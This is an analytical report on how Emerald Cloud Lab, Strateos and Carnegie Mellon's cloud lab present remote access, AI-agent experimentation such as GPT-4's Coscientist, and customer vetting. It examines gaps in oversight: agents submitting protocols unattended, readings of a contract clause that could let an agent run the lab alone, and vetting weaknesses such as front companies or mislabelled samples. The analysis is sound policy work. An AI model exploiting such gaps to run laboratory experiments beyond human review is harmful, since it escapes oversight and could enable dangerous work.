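# How cloud laboratory companies present remote access, AI integration and customer vetting

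## What the three laboratories are and what they offer remotely

A cloud laboratory, or cloud lab, is a highly automated laboratory that outside users operate remotely by specifying experiments in software. The user writes a protocol, the full instructions for one experiment, including materials, steps and instrument settings. Machines and technicians at the lab carry it out, and the user reads the results on a computer that may be in another country. Most of the work is in biology and chemistry, much of it for drug companies.

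Emerald Cloud Lab (ECL), a company in Austin, Texas, sells access to a facility that many customers share. Strateos, a Californian company, began in the same business but shifted in 2023 towards building cloud labs on its clients' premises. Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh opened a cloud lab in 2024 that runs on ECL's software. In July 2026, Boston University (2026) announced a $20 million award from the National Science Foundation towards a national network of such labs. The person giving the instructions never enters the building, so a cloud lab's operator needs another way to know who that person is and what the experiment is for.

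Most public information about the three labs comes from the organisations themselves, in advertising, user documentation, contract terms and remarks to reporters. Contract terms, which customers can enforce, commit a company to far more than a slogan on its home page does. Documentation for paying users tends to be the better guide to how a lab works, since those users would soon notice mistakes.

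The nearest older business is the contract research organisation (CRO), whose staff carry out experiments for clients. Emerald Cloud Lab (ECL) explains the difference in its *Cloud Case* on its customer Pragma Bio, a natural-products start-up. Pragma already had analytical chemists and wanted to hand over the execution of its experiments while keeping the design. At a cloud lab, the customer makes all the scientific decisions and has to know which instruments to use and why. ECL says a CRO puts a layer of consultation between design and execution, and typically charges by the sample. Pragma was glad to avoid that consultation, but that is also when an outside scientist would ordinarily ask what an experiment is meant to achieve.

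Laboratory automation is much older than cloud labs, and many laboratories own robots that move liquids between plates. The people who use these robots usually work for the organisation that owns them, and they prepare the samples by hand before a run. Emerald Cloud Lab reserves the term "cloud lab" for facilities where software controls every step, including sample preparation, from anywhere. The private labs that Strateos now designs fall between the two, because they can be controlled remotely, as in a cloud lab, but are inside the client's own building.

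### One experiment at ECL

Users first have to get their materials to Austin. Emerald Cloud Lab's *ShipToECL*, a page of user documentation last modified in September 2025, describes the command for this. Users enter each sample and its container, print identification stickers and ship the package. If they give no mass or volume, ECL measures the amount on arrival. Users with nothing to send can order materials through the software or have another supplier ship to ECL directly, so they can run experiments on material they have never handled. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Sample Shipments* also lists a function for registering companies that make custom samples to order.

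The user then writes the protocol in Command Center, ECL's application, either by pointing and clicking or by typing commands in Symbolic Lab Language (SLL), ECL's programming language for protocols. Wolfram's *Emerald Cloud Lab* describes SLL as a specialised extension of Wolfram Language, the general-purpose language behind Mathematica. ECL made SLL open source for research in August 2023, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Emerald Cloud Lab makes Symbolic Lab Language open source for research* (2023). Anyone can now study the language, but users need an account to have ECL run an experiment.

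Emerald Cloud Lab's software fills in settings that the user leaves out. Its *Pellet* command, for example, spins a sample in a centrifuge until the solids collect at the bottom, draws off the liquid and, if the user wishes, mixes the solids into fresh liquid. Once the user has named the sample, the software picks a suitable centrifuge and sets it to run for five minutes at a fifth of its maximum speed. If the user asks for fresh liquid without naming one, the software chooses purified water. The user can override any of these values. Another option determines whether a robotic work cell or a human operator performs the step.

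A submitted protocol may have to wait twice. Each account has a number of "lab threads", the most experiments it can have running at one time. A protocol above that limit waits in a backlog until a thread comes free, and Emerald Cloud Lab's *BacklogTime* function estimates how long that will take. The protocol then joins the queue for the lab itself, where Emerald Cloud Lab's *QueueTime* estimates the wait from recent waiting times for the same type of protocol. In its *Instrumentation Catalog*, the company promises that experiments start within 24 hours of submission. That is plausible for a customer with a free thread, but a customer who has filled every thread must wait for earlier work to finish. The company is less precise about results, which it promises within hours of having the idea and, later in the same catalogue, "in just a few days".

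Machines and staff then carry out the experiment at Emerald Cloud Lab (ECL). ECL advertises experiments with "no physical labor involved", which is true for the customer, but its staff do some of the work by hand. Its website counts manual techniques among its strengths, including solid handling, freeze-drying and preparing stock solutions, all of which are awkward to automate. Customers script these steps like any others, and operators in the building perform them, following instructions from software called Engine. Lab Manager's *This Lab Allows Scientists to Conduct Experiments Remotely at Any Time* states that "ECL staff conduct the experiments". The staff also receive shipments, maintain the instruments and deal with faults. When a protocol or machine runs into trouble, ECL's own team receives a ticket, a record type that ECL documents in Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Troubleshooting,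 Ticket]*.

Emerald Cloud Lab (ECL)'s figures for the start-up Pragma show how much human work remains. In the first quarter of 2024, Pragma ran 1,208 samples through liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry, techniques that separate a mixture and identify its molecules by mass. Pragma's staff spent about 18 hours writing code, while ECL's technicians spent about 578 hours, or nearly half an hour per sample. ECL presents the ratio as a 32-fold amplification of the customer's output. But the ratio compares the customer's hours with the technicians' hours, so it mainly measures labour that shifted from Pragma to ECL. Calculating how much time automation saved would require knowing how long the same samples take at an ordinary bench, which ECL does not report.

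ECL stores the data in its Constellation database, which links each measurement to the protocol, sample, instrument and room conditions, so users can trace a result or repeat the experiment with fresh material. Customers can analyse the data in Command Center or pull them into their own systems. Pragma has a dashboard in its office that shows the progress of its laboratory protocols alongside website traffic.

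Customers can also automate the instructions they send to the lab. In *How Emerald Cloud Lab is revolutionizing the laboratory using AWS*, ECL engineers Smith and Hou describe Manifold, a service that ECL put into full use in November 2021. They write that customers can run arbitrary code on it with full access to the database and to the laboratory's APIs, the interfaces through which other programs send commands to the lab's software. Jobs can start at a set time or when something in the database changes, so nobody has to be at a keyboard when an instruction reaches the lab.

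### ECL's pitch, its age and its address

Emerald Cloud Lab (ECL) sells its service as a substitute for having a laboratory. It offers more than 200 instrument models through one software interface, in a facility that operates around the clock, every day of the year. ECL says that some customers run start-ups or teach graduate classes without a traditional lab. Smith and Hou estimate that equipping a biotech lab can cost $10 million or more. As evidence of demand, ECL cites its own 2013 survey of 130 scientists, in which 80 per cent reported trouble getting access to equipment.

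Some of the numbers do not sit well together. ECL told a reporter in 2021 that it had about 190 types of instrument. It now advertises "over 200" on its website and "240+" in the Pragma case study. Yet in its catalogue Emerald Cloud Lab also claims to add about five new models a month, which would come to some 60 a year. Either that rate is recent, or ECL retires old models nearly as fast, or it counts "types" and "models" differently. The productivity claims wander in a similar way. The catalogue has scientists running three to five times as many experiments as in a conventional lab, while Smith and Hou have five to eight times, in both cases without an account of how ECL measured it. And although the website offers "nearly any" test-tube experiment in biology or chemistry, it marks organic and synthetic chemistry as "coming soon". (The catalogue already has a chapter on organic synthesis.)

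Brian Frezza and D.J. Kleinbaum founded Emerald Therapeutics in 2010 to develop antiviral drugs. They wrote software to run their own instruments, and in 2014 they began offering the lab to outsiders as Emerald Cloud Lab (ECL). The two businesses separated in 2016, which ECL's website gives as its founding year. The more than a decade of development that ECL cites includes work done before the company existed in its current form.

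ECL is now based in Austin, Texas, though older pages and press reports correctly placed it in South San Francisco at the time. On 28 February 2023 Emerald Cloud Lab (2023) announced the move, which it said would allow a wider range of experiments and greater throughput. Becker's Hospital Review's *Digital biotech company cuts jobs, shuts down San Francisco offices* quotes ECL's legally required layoff notice as saying that the company could not find suitable premises in the Bay Area. It also reports a plan to cut 30 jobs, with staff encouraged to reapply in Texas. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2023) lists a $5 million renovation for ECL in Austin, with work due to run from May 2023 to May 2024. In 2026, ECL's website gives that building as its address, and its shipping instructions direct samples to Austin.

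### Strateos and the move to clients' own sites

Strateos formed in 2019, when Transcriptic merged with 3Scan, a tissue-imaging company. Transcriptic started in 2012 and ran robotic experiments, such as DNA cloning, for customers who ordered them online. It also created Autoprotocol, an open format for writing protocols as structured text that people can read and machines can execute. An Autoprotocol file lists the containers an experiment needs, then the operations to perform on them, in order. Autoprotocol served roughly the same purpose as SLL does at ECL, though SLL is a full programming language and Autoprotocol is a data format.

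By October 2021 Strateos had labs in Menlo Park and San Diego, with up to 14,000 square feet and more than 100 instruments between them. It had launched a remote-controlled robotic lab with one of its partners, the drug company Eli Lilly, according to a headline in Lab Manager's *All by Strateos*. Strateos sold three services, called "Control Our Lab", "Control Your Lab" and "Build Your Lab". Only the first was a cloud lab in ECL's sense. The other two supplied Strateos's software, and its designers if needed, to laboratories owned by others.

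In April 2023 Strateos announced that it was reorganising around the second kind of work, designing and deploying cloud labs on customers' own sites. Its LodeStar software would schedule experiments, control the instruments and collect the data. The company attributed the change to demand from drug makers and said it had just completed multimillion-dollar design programmes with two of the 20 largest. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Strateos shifts strategy to on-site cloud labs* (2023) carried the same explanation. It may well be true, but the announcement mentions staffing changes as well as new hires, and Strateos gave no figures for its hosted labs, so it is unclear how well that business was doing.

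The shift changes who controls access to the instruments. A company that rents out its own lab chooses its customers. In a private lab, the client would normally decide which employees and partners may log in, and Strateos would supply the software.

It is unclear whether Strateos still sells hosted access in 2026. On an undated web page that was still online in September 2025, Strateos invites customers to use its labs in Menlo Park and San Diego. A customer submits a protocol, Strateos's team reviews it and advises on strategy and design, and the two sides agree on a work plan with milestones and a payment schedule. Strateos then implements the workflow, which the customer can run from a web browser or through an API. This arrangement is much closer to a CRO than ECL's is, although Strateos presents it as an alternative to one. The service may have ended while the page stayed online. The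 company's April 2023 description of itself mentions only private cloud labs, and there seems to be no 2026 statement from Strateos that confirms whether it still offers hosted access.

### The Carnegie Mellon lab

CMU announced its lab at the end of August 2021. Frezza and Kleinbaum, both CMU graduates, had proposed the idea four years earlier to Rebecca Doerge, dean of the university's Mellon College of Science. By her account in Tradeline's *Carnegie Mellon to Open First-Ever Academic Cloud Lab* (2023), convincing her took close to eight months. CMU staff began training on ECL's existing facility in late 2019. A few months later the pandemic closed most of the campus's labs, and some teachers moved their classes onto ECL.

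The university would pay the project's $40 million cost, Castellanos (2021) reported in *The Wall Street Journal*. Doerge put the running costs at about $3.5 million a year. CMU would own the building, the instruments and any resulting intellectual property, while ECL would hold the software licence. Although the lab carries the university's name, ECL's technicians would set it up and run it for the first few years, including handling the samples.

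In the announcement of the lab (Carnegie Mellon University, 2021), Doerge said that it "will democratize science for researchers and students", because cost and location would no longer limit what they could do. CMU researchers would come first, and after them the university hoped to make time for high school students, smaller universities and local start-ups. Early accounts differed on how open the lab would be. In an interview with MacDonald, in *Building the World’s First University Cloud Lab*, Doerge repeated the plan to let others in, while Toby Blackburn, ECL's head of business development, described the lab as "wholly dedicated" to the CMU community. By January 2023, Tradeline had reported that 80 per cent of the capacity would go to CMU and its collaborators, and that local life-science start-ups could rent the other 20 per cent. Doerge hoped to make a profit from those rents within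 four years. The split gave high schools and smaller universities no share of their own.

The opening of Carnegie Mellon University's lab slipped by nearly two years. Construction was first due to finish in summer 2022. In January 2023 the university expected construction to finish by May and the lab to be fully operational that autumn, while its project page gave late summer or early autumn 2023. Workshop visitors toured the lab in November 2023, but the university was still writing about what the lab "will allow" researchers to do. The lab opened in spring 2024, according to *A new frontier of science* (2024), a presentation on the CMU Libraries' work to support the lab's users.

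The building is close to the size Castellanos had reported, about 20,000 square feet. *The World's First University Cloud Lab*, by the architects Strada, gives 16,551 square feet for the lab and another 2,700 for offices. The number of instruments is harder to check because the promised figures varied. The university's announcement said "more than 100" types, while the newspaper gave about 200 on the same occasion.

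There is much less evidence so far for the promise to democratise science. *A new frontier of science* describes the use of such labs in universities as largely uncharted, since their makers configured them mainly for industry. It names several obstacles that remained after the opening: the university still had to adapt a closed workflow for open sharing, users needed teaching, and rules and funding arrangements would take time to develop. These obstacles are hard to reconcile with Doerge's remark to Tradeline that anyone with an original idea and internet access could use the lab to compete at the same level. According to its user page, the CMU Cloud Lab lets anyone join its online discussions and reuse its public protocols, but it requires training before giving access to the lab itself. While raising money for the project, CMU asked donors for $100,000 to train 20 people. It is not clear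 how much of the promised 20 per cent outside users have taken up.

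## What the laboratories mean by AI-driven experiments

Carnegie Mellon University promised "a universal platform for artificial intelligence-driven experimentation" when it announced its lab in 2021. ECL lists "AI Driven Laboratory Research" among the uses of its own lab. Such phrases can refer to four different things. Machine learning may analyse the results of an experiment that a person designed. Software may help a person write a protocol. In closed-loop experimentation, software chooses the next experiment based on the results of the last. An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions through software tools with limited human direction, may write and submit protocols itself.

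The difference determines how much anyone knows about an experiment before it runs. A scientist who uses machine learning to interpret a measurement has already decided what to measure, while one who leaves an agent working over a weekend may not learn what it did until Monday.

Emerald Cloud Lab (ECL) advertises more than 4,500 functions for analysing and displaying data on its current, undated website, and some of them use machine learning. The site also lists AI-driven research as the last of twelve applications, but doesn't explain the term. The safest interpretation is that it means data analysis, because the analysis functions are the only AI the site describes. ECL also calls all its techniques "scriptable", but a script need not involve AI.

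Strateos made a similar claim in August 2020 in *Cloud Labs*, a slide presentation by Lee, its director of science and technology. Lee described the company's labs as "AI Compatible" and explained this as "Leverage clean data, validate models". This is a claim about data, that the lab's results are clean enough for testing a customer's models. In January 2023 Tradeline reported that users of the planned CMU lab would have "artificial intelligence tools". The work it described for them was also analysis, in this case of large data sets.

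Claims about help with designing protocols are rarer. ECL's website mentions "design of experiment style optimization". Design of experiments is a statistical method, much older than today's AI, for choosing which combinations of conditions to test. It helps a person plan, unless the software also picks each new round by itself. The clearest statement at CMU came in December 2023 from Gabe Gomes, a chemist and chemical engineer, who told Duffy in *CMU-Designed Artificially Intelligent Coscientist Automates Scientific Discovery* that language models would help remove a major barrier to using automated labs, the need to write code.

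CMU's 2021 promise fits closed-loop experimentation best. The lab's website later explained that AI would use data from one experiment to inform the next. Strada, the building's architects, quote that passage on an undated page, *Revolutionizing Research Through Automation at the CMU Cloud Lab*. The claims about agents also come mainly from CMU, starting with a system called Coscientist.

### Coscientist, 2023

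Coscientist was built around GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues) described it in *Nature* in December 2023. Three of the four authors were at CMU, and the fourth, Ben Kline, worked at ECL. In the April 2023 preprint, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, the CMU team had thanked Kline, ECL's co-founder Brian Frezza and a colleague for help parsing ECL's documentation.

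A user typed a request in plain English. One instance of GPT-4, called the Planner, then worked on it using four commands to search the web, run calculations in Python, look up technical documentation and send code to laboratory equipment. The Planner received the output of each command and chose the next step. If the code failed, the Planner could rewrite it.

The article describes only one physical experiment at ECL. GPT-4 did not know SLL, ECL's protocol language, so the team supplied the documentation. Coscientist picked the right SLL function for every request in the test. A separate GPT-4 model then condensed the instructions for one function, and the Planner used them to write code for high-performance liquid chromatography, which separates the components of a liquid. The sample was a caffeine standard, a solution of known content. ECL's own software chose the column, the solvents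 and how the solvent mixture changed during the run, which are many of the decisions a chemist would normally make. The code ran successfully, but an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample. Boiko and colleagues took this as a sign that cloud labs need automated quality control. In another test, without an experiment, Coscientist searched a list of 1,110 kinds of sample in ECL's catalogue.

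The article does not say whether Coscientist or a person submitted the code to ECL. If a person did, the agent helped with the protocol for the ECL run but did not operate the lab.

The team ran the more demanding chemistry outside ECL, on an Opentrons OT-2, a benchtop robot that moves small volumes of liquid. They asked Coscientist for two standard reactions that join carbon atoms, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, and provided a plate of stock solutions. Coscientist looked up suitable conditions, chose the reagents, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. It got the name of one command wrong, then corrected it after consulting the manual. Chemical analysis found the intended product in both mixtures. People moved the plates by hand, but the team states that no human took part in the decisions. In an easier exercise, identifying three coloured solutions from how they absorbed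 light, Coscientist needed a hint from a person.

In the test that most resembled closed-loop experimentation, Coscientist proposed reaction conditions, received the yield and proposed again, for up to 20 rounds. The yields came from two existing datasets in which chemists had measured every combination, so the test involved no laboratory. On the Suzuki data, GPT-4 outperformed a standard Bayesian optimisation, a common statistical method for this kind of search. The researchers could not tell whether GPT-4 had seen the data in training, although they thought its first guesses would have been better if it had.

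Coscientist wrote working code for a cloud lab, planned real chemistry on a small robot and learned from results in a simulation, but it did not do all three together. Frezza told Duffy that the work "demonstrated the value of self-driving experimentation". That is generous if he meant a single caffeine run at ECL. Its developers released a simpler version but withheld the full code and prompts for safety reasons, pending US regulation of AI in science.

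Gomes planned to develop the technology further for use with CMU's cloud lab, but little has been published about what came of that. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review from July 2025, found few accounts of AI-driven experiments in any cloud lab. In *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (May 2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote that most research on AI scientists still stops short of the physical laboratory. They partly blame the interfaces. They argue that ECL's web console and programming language make users spell out operations step by step, which is laborious and prone to error. They would prefer an agent to declare an experiment and other software to check it for safety and work out the steps. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a survey from September 2026, is more positive about the field and concludes that language-model systems can close parts of the experimental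 loop within a bounded set-up.

No later experiment by an AI agent at Emerald Cloud Lab (ECL) seems to be public. This is weak evidence that none took place, because companies seldom publish routine work. The *ECL Terms of Service Agreement* (2023) also requires customers to get written permission before they communicate publicly about their use of the lab.

Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company that competes with ECL, provides a clearer example of AI ordering its own experiments. It worked with OpenAI to have GPT-5 order and run experiments in Ginkgo's automated lab. Ginkgo then opened a cloud lab that gave the public far less freedom, according to LabCritics' *Ginkgo Bioworks Takes a Step Closer to Experiments-as-a-Service with AI Integration*. At launch it offered three protocols, all tested by Ginkgo. Customers could not send in samples, and they received only data, not materials.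 An AI agent judged whether a request was feasible and estimated the price, so for the public the AI helped with planning. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, said the limits were for reliability, because customers of earlier cloud labs had blamed the lab when their own untested protocols failed. ECL lets customers design their own experiments, so an AI agent would have much more freedom in choosing experiments there, if ECL allowed one to use the lab.

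### Whether an AI agent may use ECL

Under clause 2.3 of ECL's terms, dated 20 October 2023 and still posted in July 2026, the lab "may be used only by a human being" through ECL's interface and APIs. Without ECL's prior written agreement, customers may not use "a robot, crawler, script, or organized group of humans" to access the lab repeatedly "beyond its intended use", probe its internal workings with systematic queries, index it, train machine learning models, or do anything else that ECL thinks endangers its system. ECL may suspend or terminate the access of anyone who does.

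Suppose a drug company gives an AI agent access to its ECL account. The agent writes a protocol, submits it through an API, reads the result and submits another. Nobody at the drug company looks at the protocols before they run.

On a strict reading, the company breaks the contract with the agent's first submission, because the agent is using the lab and is not a human being. The sentence mentions APIs, but only as one way a human may use the lab. The clause provides for advance permission in its list of forbidden uses but not in its opening rule, so the company would need ECL to waive that rule, which the terms allow ECL to do in writing.

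On a permissive reading, the company is the user and the agent is its tool. The terms elsewhere define a "User" as an individual or an entity with an account, so "human being" cannot be wholly literal, or companies could not be customers. APIs exist for programs to use, and ECL's own Manifold service runs customers' code when nobody is at a keyboard. If the opening rule shut out all software, there would be little point in listing particular things that scripts may not do. Submitting experiments is also what the lab is for, so it is hardly "beyond its intended use". And the customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account, whether a person or a program did it. (The terms also let customers share a private key with their "agents and subcontractors", but in a contract from 2023 that almost certainly means people and firms.)

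The permissive reading is convincing for ordinary scripts, which repeat a person's choices, but less so for the drug company's agent, which makes the choices itself. "Only by a human being" must exclude something, and one sensible interpretation is that a human has to decide on each experiment even if a program sends it. A scientist could then read and submit a protocol drafted by an AI, but could not leave the agent to run the lab alone. ECL has apparently never said publicly which reading it intends. It knew that AI could write SLL when it issued these terms, six months after the Coscientist preprint, but the clause itself may be older, and much of the wording resembles website rules against automated copying. In practice ECL's view is likely to prevail, because it can refuse any experiment for any reason.

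The ban on training models could also affect customers who don't use an agent. Closed-loop software often fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to choose the next experiment, then refits it with the new results. The clause covers "any machine learning models", so read literally, it requires written permission for a script that does this with data from ECL. ECL may have meant only to protect its own software and documentation, since customers own their data and may download the raw results, and ECL advertises the data as "model quality".

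On the strict reading, the phrase "AI Driven Laboratory Research" therefore covers much less. Customers could use AI to analyse results and draft protocols, but a person would have to submit every round of a closed loop. On the permissive reading, the phrase could also cover the drug company's unattended agent. The drug company could not cite the advertising to settle which reading applies, because the terms exclude marketing materials from the policies that form part of the contract. The terms also do not require customers to tell ECL when an AI agent is choosing their experiments.

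### CMU's AI Science Foundry

Carnegie Mellon University is much more explicit about agents. In July 2026 it announced that its AI Science Foundry would receive up to $20 million over four years from the National Science Foundation (NSF). The announcement, *Carnegie Mellon's AI Science Foundry Selected by NSF*, describes a platform that connects more than 80 robotically controlled instruments across two cloud labs. The system includes AI agents, and the university promises continuous "AI-guided design-test-learn cycles", so it is claiming both agents and closed-loop experimentation. Early projects include polymers for data centres, pigments from microbes, miniature tissues for personalised medicine and aluminium alloys for aircraft engines.

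The award is part of a programme in which NSF is giving $380 million to 20 teams for a national network of automated labs. Researchers elsewhere will be able to run AI workflows they have programmed themselves. NSF's Erwin Gianchandani envisions software that generates and tests hypotheses in a continuous cycle, with researchers and students alongside "at every step of the way". CMU's announcement emphasises autonomy more and does not specify which decisions a person would still have to approve.

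The Foundry appears to include the lab that CMU built with ECL, though the university's announcement does not mention ECL. TribLive, a Pittsburgh news outlet, reported after a tour that the Foundry was a $50 million site on Penn Avenue that had been running since 2024. CMU gave a Penn Avenue address for its lab based on ECL's platform, which also opened in 2024. The funding rules are also consistent with the Foundry including an existing lab, since NSF's *Test Bed* invited proposals only from existing shared facilities or similar labs and ruled out paying for new ones. CMU does not name the two cloud labs, so it is unclear what the second one is.

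The count of 80 instruments is not comparable with the 200 or more that CMU used to advertise. The newer figure counts robotically controlled instruments on the Foundry's platform, while the older one may have included equipment that technicians operate by hand. The difference is therefore not evidence that the lab has shrunk.

It is also uncertain whether ECL's software still runs there. Carnegie Mellon University's job advertisement *Scientific Operations*, from no later than July 2024, described the lab as using the same software as ECL's facility in Austin, so either site could carry out any operation. That seems to be the last public statement on the subject. The "specialized autonomous platform" in the 2026 announcement may have replaced ECL's software, or may pass instructions to it. If the two sites still use the same software, a protocol that an agent writes for Pittsburgh could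 in principle also run in Austin, where clause 2.3 applies. It is unclear whether CMU has a similar rule for its own users. The university licenses ECL's software under a separate agreement, which neither side appears to have published.

People were still working at the benches when TribLive visited. Bingda Li, a doctoral student and co-founder of the start-up Whelix, had an almost entirely custom-made, AI-powered robot that grows cells. Li can give it a task on a Friday afternoon and find the analyses finished on Monday morning. This is a good example of a lab working unattended, but Li still sets the task, and the example provides little evidence about whether agents there choose experiments.

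In a second federal project, funded by the Department of Energy, agents will do a more basic task. A team under Herman Herman, director of CMU's National Robotics Engineering Center, will develop agents that write the instructions for laboratory robots. Engineers now program each robot and instrument separately. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Connecting Autonomous Laboratories to Speed Scientific Advancement*, the agents will first practise on "digital twins", virtual copies of each lab, and refine the instructions before any real machine receives them. The team plans demonstrations at the Foundry and tests at two national laboratories, Argonne and Lawrence Livermore. Such an agent could take over this programming while a scientist still chose the experiment.

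The project's grant is for a first phase, to find promising approaches and evaluate whether they speed up discovery, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Lead Three DOE Genesis Mission Awards*. CMU's longer-term ambition is broader. In the undated essay *Supercharging American Innovation*, its vice president for research, Theresa Mayer, proposes a national network to "connect autonomous agents across institutional boundaries". An agent at one institution might then send work to a lab at another, where the staff have never met the scientist responsible for it. A digital twin could warn those staff that a robot arm was about to hit something, but they would need some other way to judge whether the experiment should run at all.

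## What the laboratories say about who may use them and for what

Three kinds of check could help a cloud lab decide whether to run an experiment. Access control uses accounts, passwords, keys and permissions to limit who can log in and what they can see or do. Customer vetting means checking who a customer is and whether they have a legitimate purpose, before and during service. Experiment review means checking what a submitted protocol would do or what a sample contains, whoever submitted it.

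A lab can be strong on one of these and do nothing about another. Someone who steals a scientist's password gets past access control, however carefully the lab vetted the scientist's employer. A front company that guards its passwords well will pass every access check, and the lab may only notice it by investigating the company. If a respected chemist at a real university orders something dangerous, by mistake or on purpose, only experiment review is likely to stop it.

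### ECL's terms of service

Emerald Cloud Lab's terms seem to be the most detailed public statement from the three labs. A customer accepts them by clicking a button or by using the lab. The table sorts the relevant clauses by kind of check and by whether the company places a duty on the customer, keeps a power for itself or makes a promise.

| | What customers must do | What ECL may do | What ECL promises to do |
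|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Keep log-ins and keys for internal use, report a compromised account, appoint an administrator for each team (clauses 1.2, 3.5, 3.8) | Suspend or permanently ban users (5.1, 6.4) | Take "reasonable and appropriate" measures to help secure customers' data (2.1) |
| Customer vetting | Give a valid email address, have authority to sign for any organisation they represent (1.2, opening paragraph) | Ask for documents that confirm the customer's rights and permissions (7.2) | Obey export and sanctions law, as customers also must (12.5) |
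| Experiment review | Describe samples truthfully, stay within the lab's biosafety level, supply permits (3.2–3.4) | Inspect data, samples and experiments, refuse any experiment, destroy or return dangerous material (2.5, 2.6, 3.4) | Certify the description of an unfamiliar hazardous substance before accepting it (3.2) |

The last promise is the most concrete. ECL keeps a database entry, called a Model, for each type of material. A customer who wants to send a potentially hazardous material that has no Model must submit one, and ECL will not accept the sample until it has certified that Model. The terms do not describe what certification involves. A hazardous material that already has a Model needs no new certification, whoever sends it, and the process depends on customers being honest about what they send.

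ECL is a Biosafety Level 2 (BSL-2) facility, the second of four US containment levels, for agents of moderate hazard. Customers may neither send nor create samples that need a higher level. They also guarantee that their experiments are not "objectively dangerous to one skilled in the art". They may not make or research illegal substances without the necessary permits, and they must give ECL documents for each restricted item. The specific laws that ECL cites here are mainly about drugs: Texas's controlled-substances code and the rules of the federal Drug Enforcement Administration. The clause does not name the federal rules on dangerous pathogens and toxins, although customers have a general duty to obey all applicable laws. (ECL seems not to have updated the terms fully when it moved. This clause cites Texas law, while the export clause still places the lab in California.)

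The terms set few limits on what the work may be for. Customers may use the lab only for scientific and technical research, not for clinical research or for diagnosing or treating patients. They may use it only for their own internal benefit and may not resell access, so a customer should not be acting on someone else's behalf. The terms do not require customers to describe the aim of their research or belong to an institution, and a user can be an individual.

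ECL's terms allow it to review experiments very thoroughly but do not oblige it to do so. These powers mainly protect the lab. ECL may inspect experiments to ensure the safety, reliability and performance of its facility, and may destroy material that poses a risk to the facility. An experiment could be safe for the technicians and instruments in Austin and still produce knowledge that somebody could use to cause harm elsewhere. The suspension clause is wider, because it covers risks to third parties and activity that may be criminal or fraudulent. When ECL suspends a customer, queued experiments do not run, but ECL may let running ones finish.

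The promise to obey sanctions law is the part of ECL's terms that comes closest to customer vetting. US sanctions forbid American companies from dealing with certain people, organisations and countries, so ECL has a strong legal reason to check customers' names against the official lists. ECL doesn't mention such a check in its terms, and the check would not reveal what an unlisted customer planned to do. ECL has clearly considered false identities, because a banned user who opens a new account "under a different identity" forfeits any money in it, but the terms do not explain how ECL would detect such a user.

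Even ECL makes promises only to its customers. Its terms give no rights to anyone else, so a member of the public could not use the contract to make ECL certify a substance or turn a customer away.

### A start-up's first experiment

A founder of a small start-up who wants to test whether its enzyme survives heating needs a valid email address to open an ECL account (clause 1.2) and, by accepting the terms, confirms having the authority to sign for the company. The terms describe no check on the founder or the company. The start-up must pay in advance (clause 4.2), and a person or organisation must accept legal and financial responsibility for the team. This gives ECL someone to bill or sue, but it may still know very little about what the company does.

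The founder then adds a colleague, which only a team's administrator can do (clause 3.8). Only members of the "Finance Team", who share a billing account, can queue experiments (clause 4.2). If the colleague only needs to look at data, ECL suggests a "Sharing Team", whose members cannot run anything (clause 3.7). These access controls are sensible, but the start-up decides who gets access, and ECL describes no check of its own on the colleague. ECL advises customers to "construct your Teams with care", and whoever accepted responsibility for the Finance Team is liable for what its members do.

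Next the start-up ships its enzyme to Austin. Clause 3.2 requires a truthful description detailed enough for ECL to process the sample, and the sample must be suitable for BSL-2 or lower. The enzyme is not hazardous, so ECL's promise to certify unfamiliar hazards does not apply. ECL may inspect the sample under clause 2.5, but it does not seem to have described any routine test of whether a tube's contents match its label.

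Finally, the colleague queues the experiment. Clause 3.1 makes the customer solely responsible for whether it is lawful and safe, and clause 3.4 lets ECL refuse it for any reason. ECL has said in an interview that it checks experiments, but the contract only gives it the right to do so.

### What ECL has told the press

In *The Analytical Lab of 2050*, Strachan (2023) interviewed D.J. Kleinbaum, ECL's co-founder and co-chief executive, and asked how ECL managed "data and biosecurity". Much of Kleinbaum's answer was about access control. ECL encrypts its data, gives every customer a unique user ID, and lets only employees into the building. On biosecurity, Kleinbaum said "Our team doesn't know what our clients are working on", but added that ECL continuously runs a wide range of checks to ensure that nothing dangerous or illegal takes place. Kleinbaum also argued that cloud labs could improve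 on ordinary ones, because ECL's software records every chemical, action and result, whereas most labs have no comparable way to audit what happened.

A lab's claim to rule out anything illegal is compatible with its claim not to know what its clients are doing if software makes the checks. A program can compare the materials in a protocol with a list of hazards, or its settings with an instrument's limits, without any employee learning what the experiment is for. The lab would then be reviewing experiments without vetting customers. Kleinbaum did not say what the checks look for, what happens when an experiment fails one, or whether a person ever reads a protocol.

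The claim that the labs know their customers is harder to trace to a company. In September 2022 Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London, told a reporter that cloud labs were saying they worked only with "trusted partners". Lentzos was summarizing the companies' position, and no representative of the three labs seems to have used the phrase on the record or explained how a partner becomes trusted. Cloud labs also told the reporter that they reviewed all scheduled experiments and had systems to flag or reject any that appeared illegal or dangerous. This claim is stronger than anything in ECL's terms, but the reporter attributed it to cloud labs in general, so it is unclear which company made it.

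### Sales and training

In practice, a start-up is unlikely to be able to run an experiment with only an email address. *What are Cloud Labs?* (Ireland, 2022) reports that ECL required new users to complete a walk-through and tutorials. Its basic service, which ran three experiments at a time, cost academic researchers about $24,000 a month, and its largest cost more than $1 million a year. A 2026 forum post, *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, reports similar prices, with ECL contracts starting above $250,000 a year. It quotes Tessa Alexanian, who wrote a primer on cloud labs for policymakers, as saying that getting started is more like having to "establish a client relationship" than opening an account and placing an order.

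People who negotiate a contract of that size would normally learn something about the customer's business, and the post's author expects them to ask about protocols and goals. ECL can also agree to extra terms in writing, so individual contracts may contain checks that the public terms lack. But the negotiators also want to make the sale, and a high price keeps out customers who can't afford it, whatever their purpose.

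Staff may have fewer opportunities to ask questions once a customer has started. Kleinbaum gave Strachan five criteria for a cloud lab, and the first is that scientists can run experiments at any hour without entering the building or consulting a human, in speech or writing. Staff at a lab that meets this standard would have to discuss a customer's purpose mostly during sales and training.

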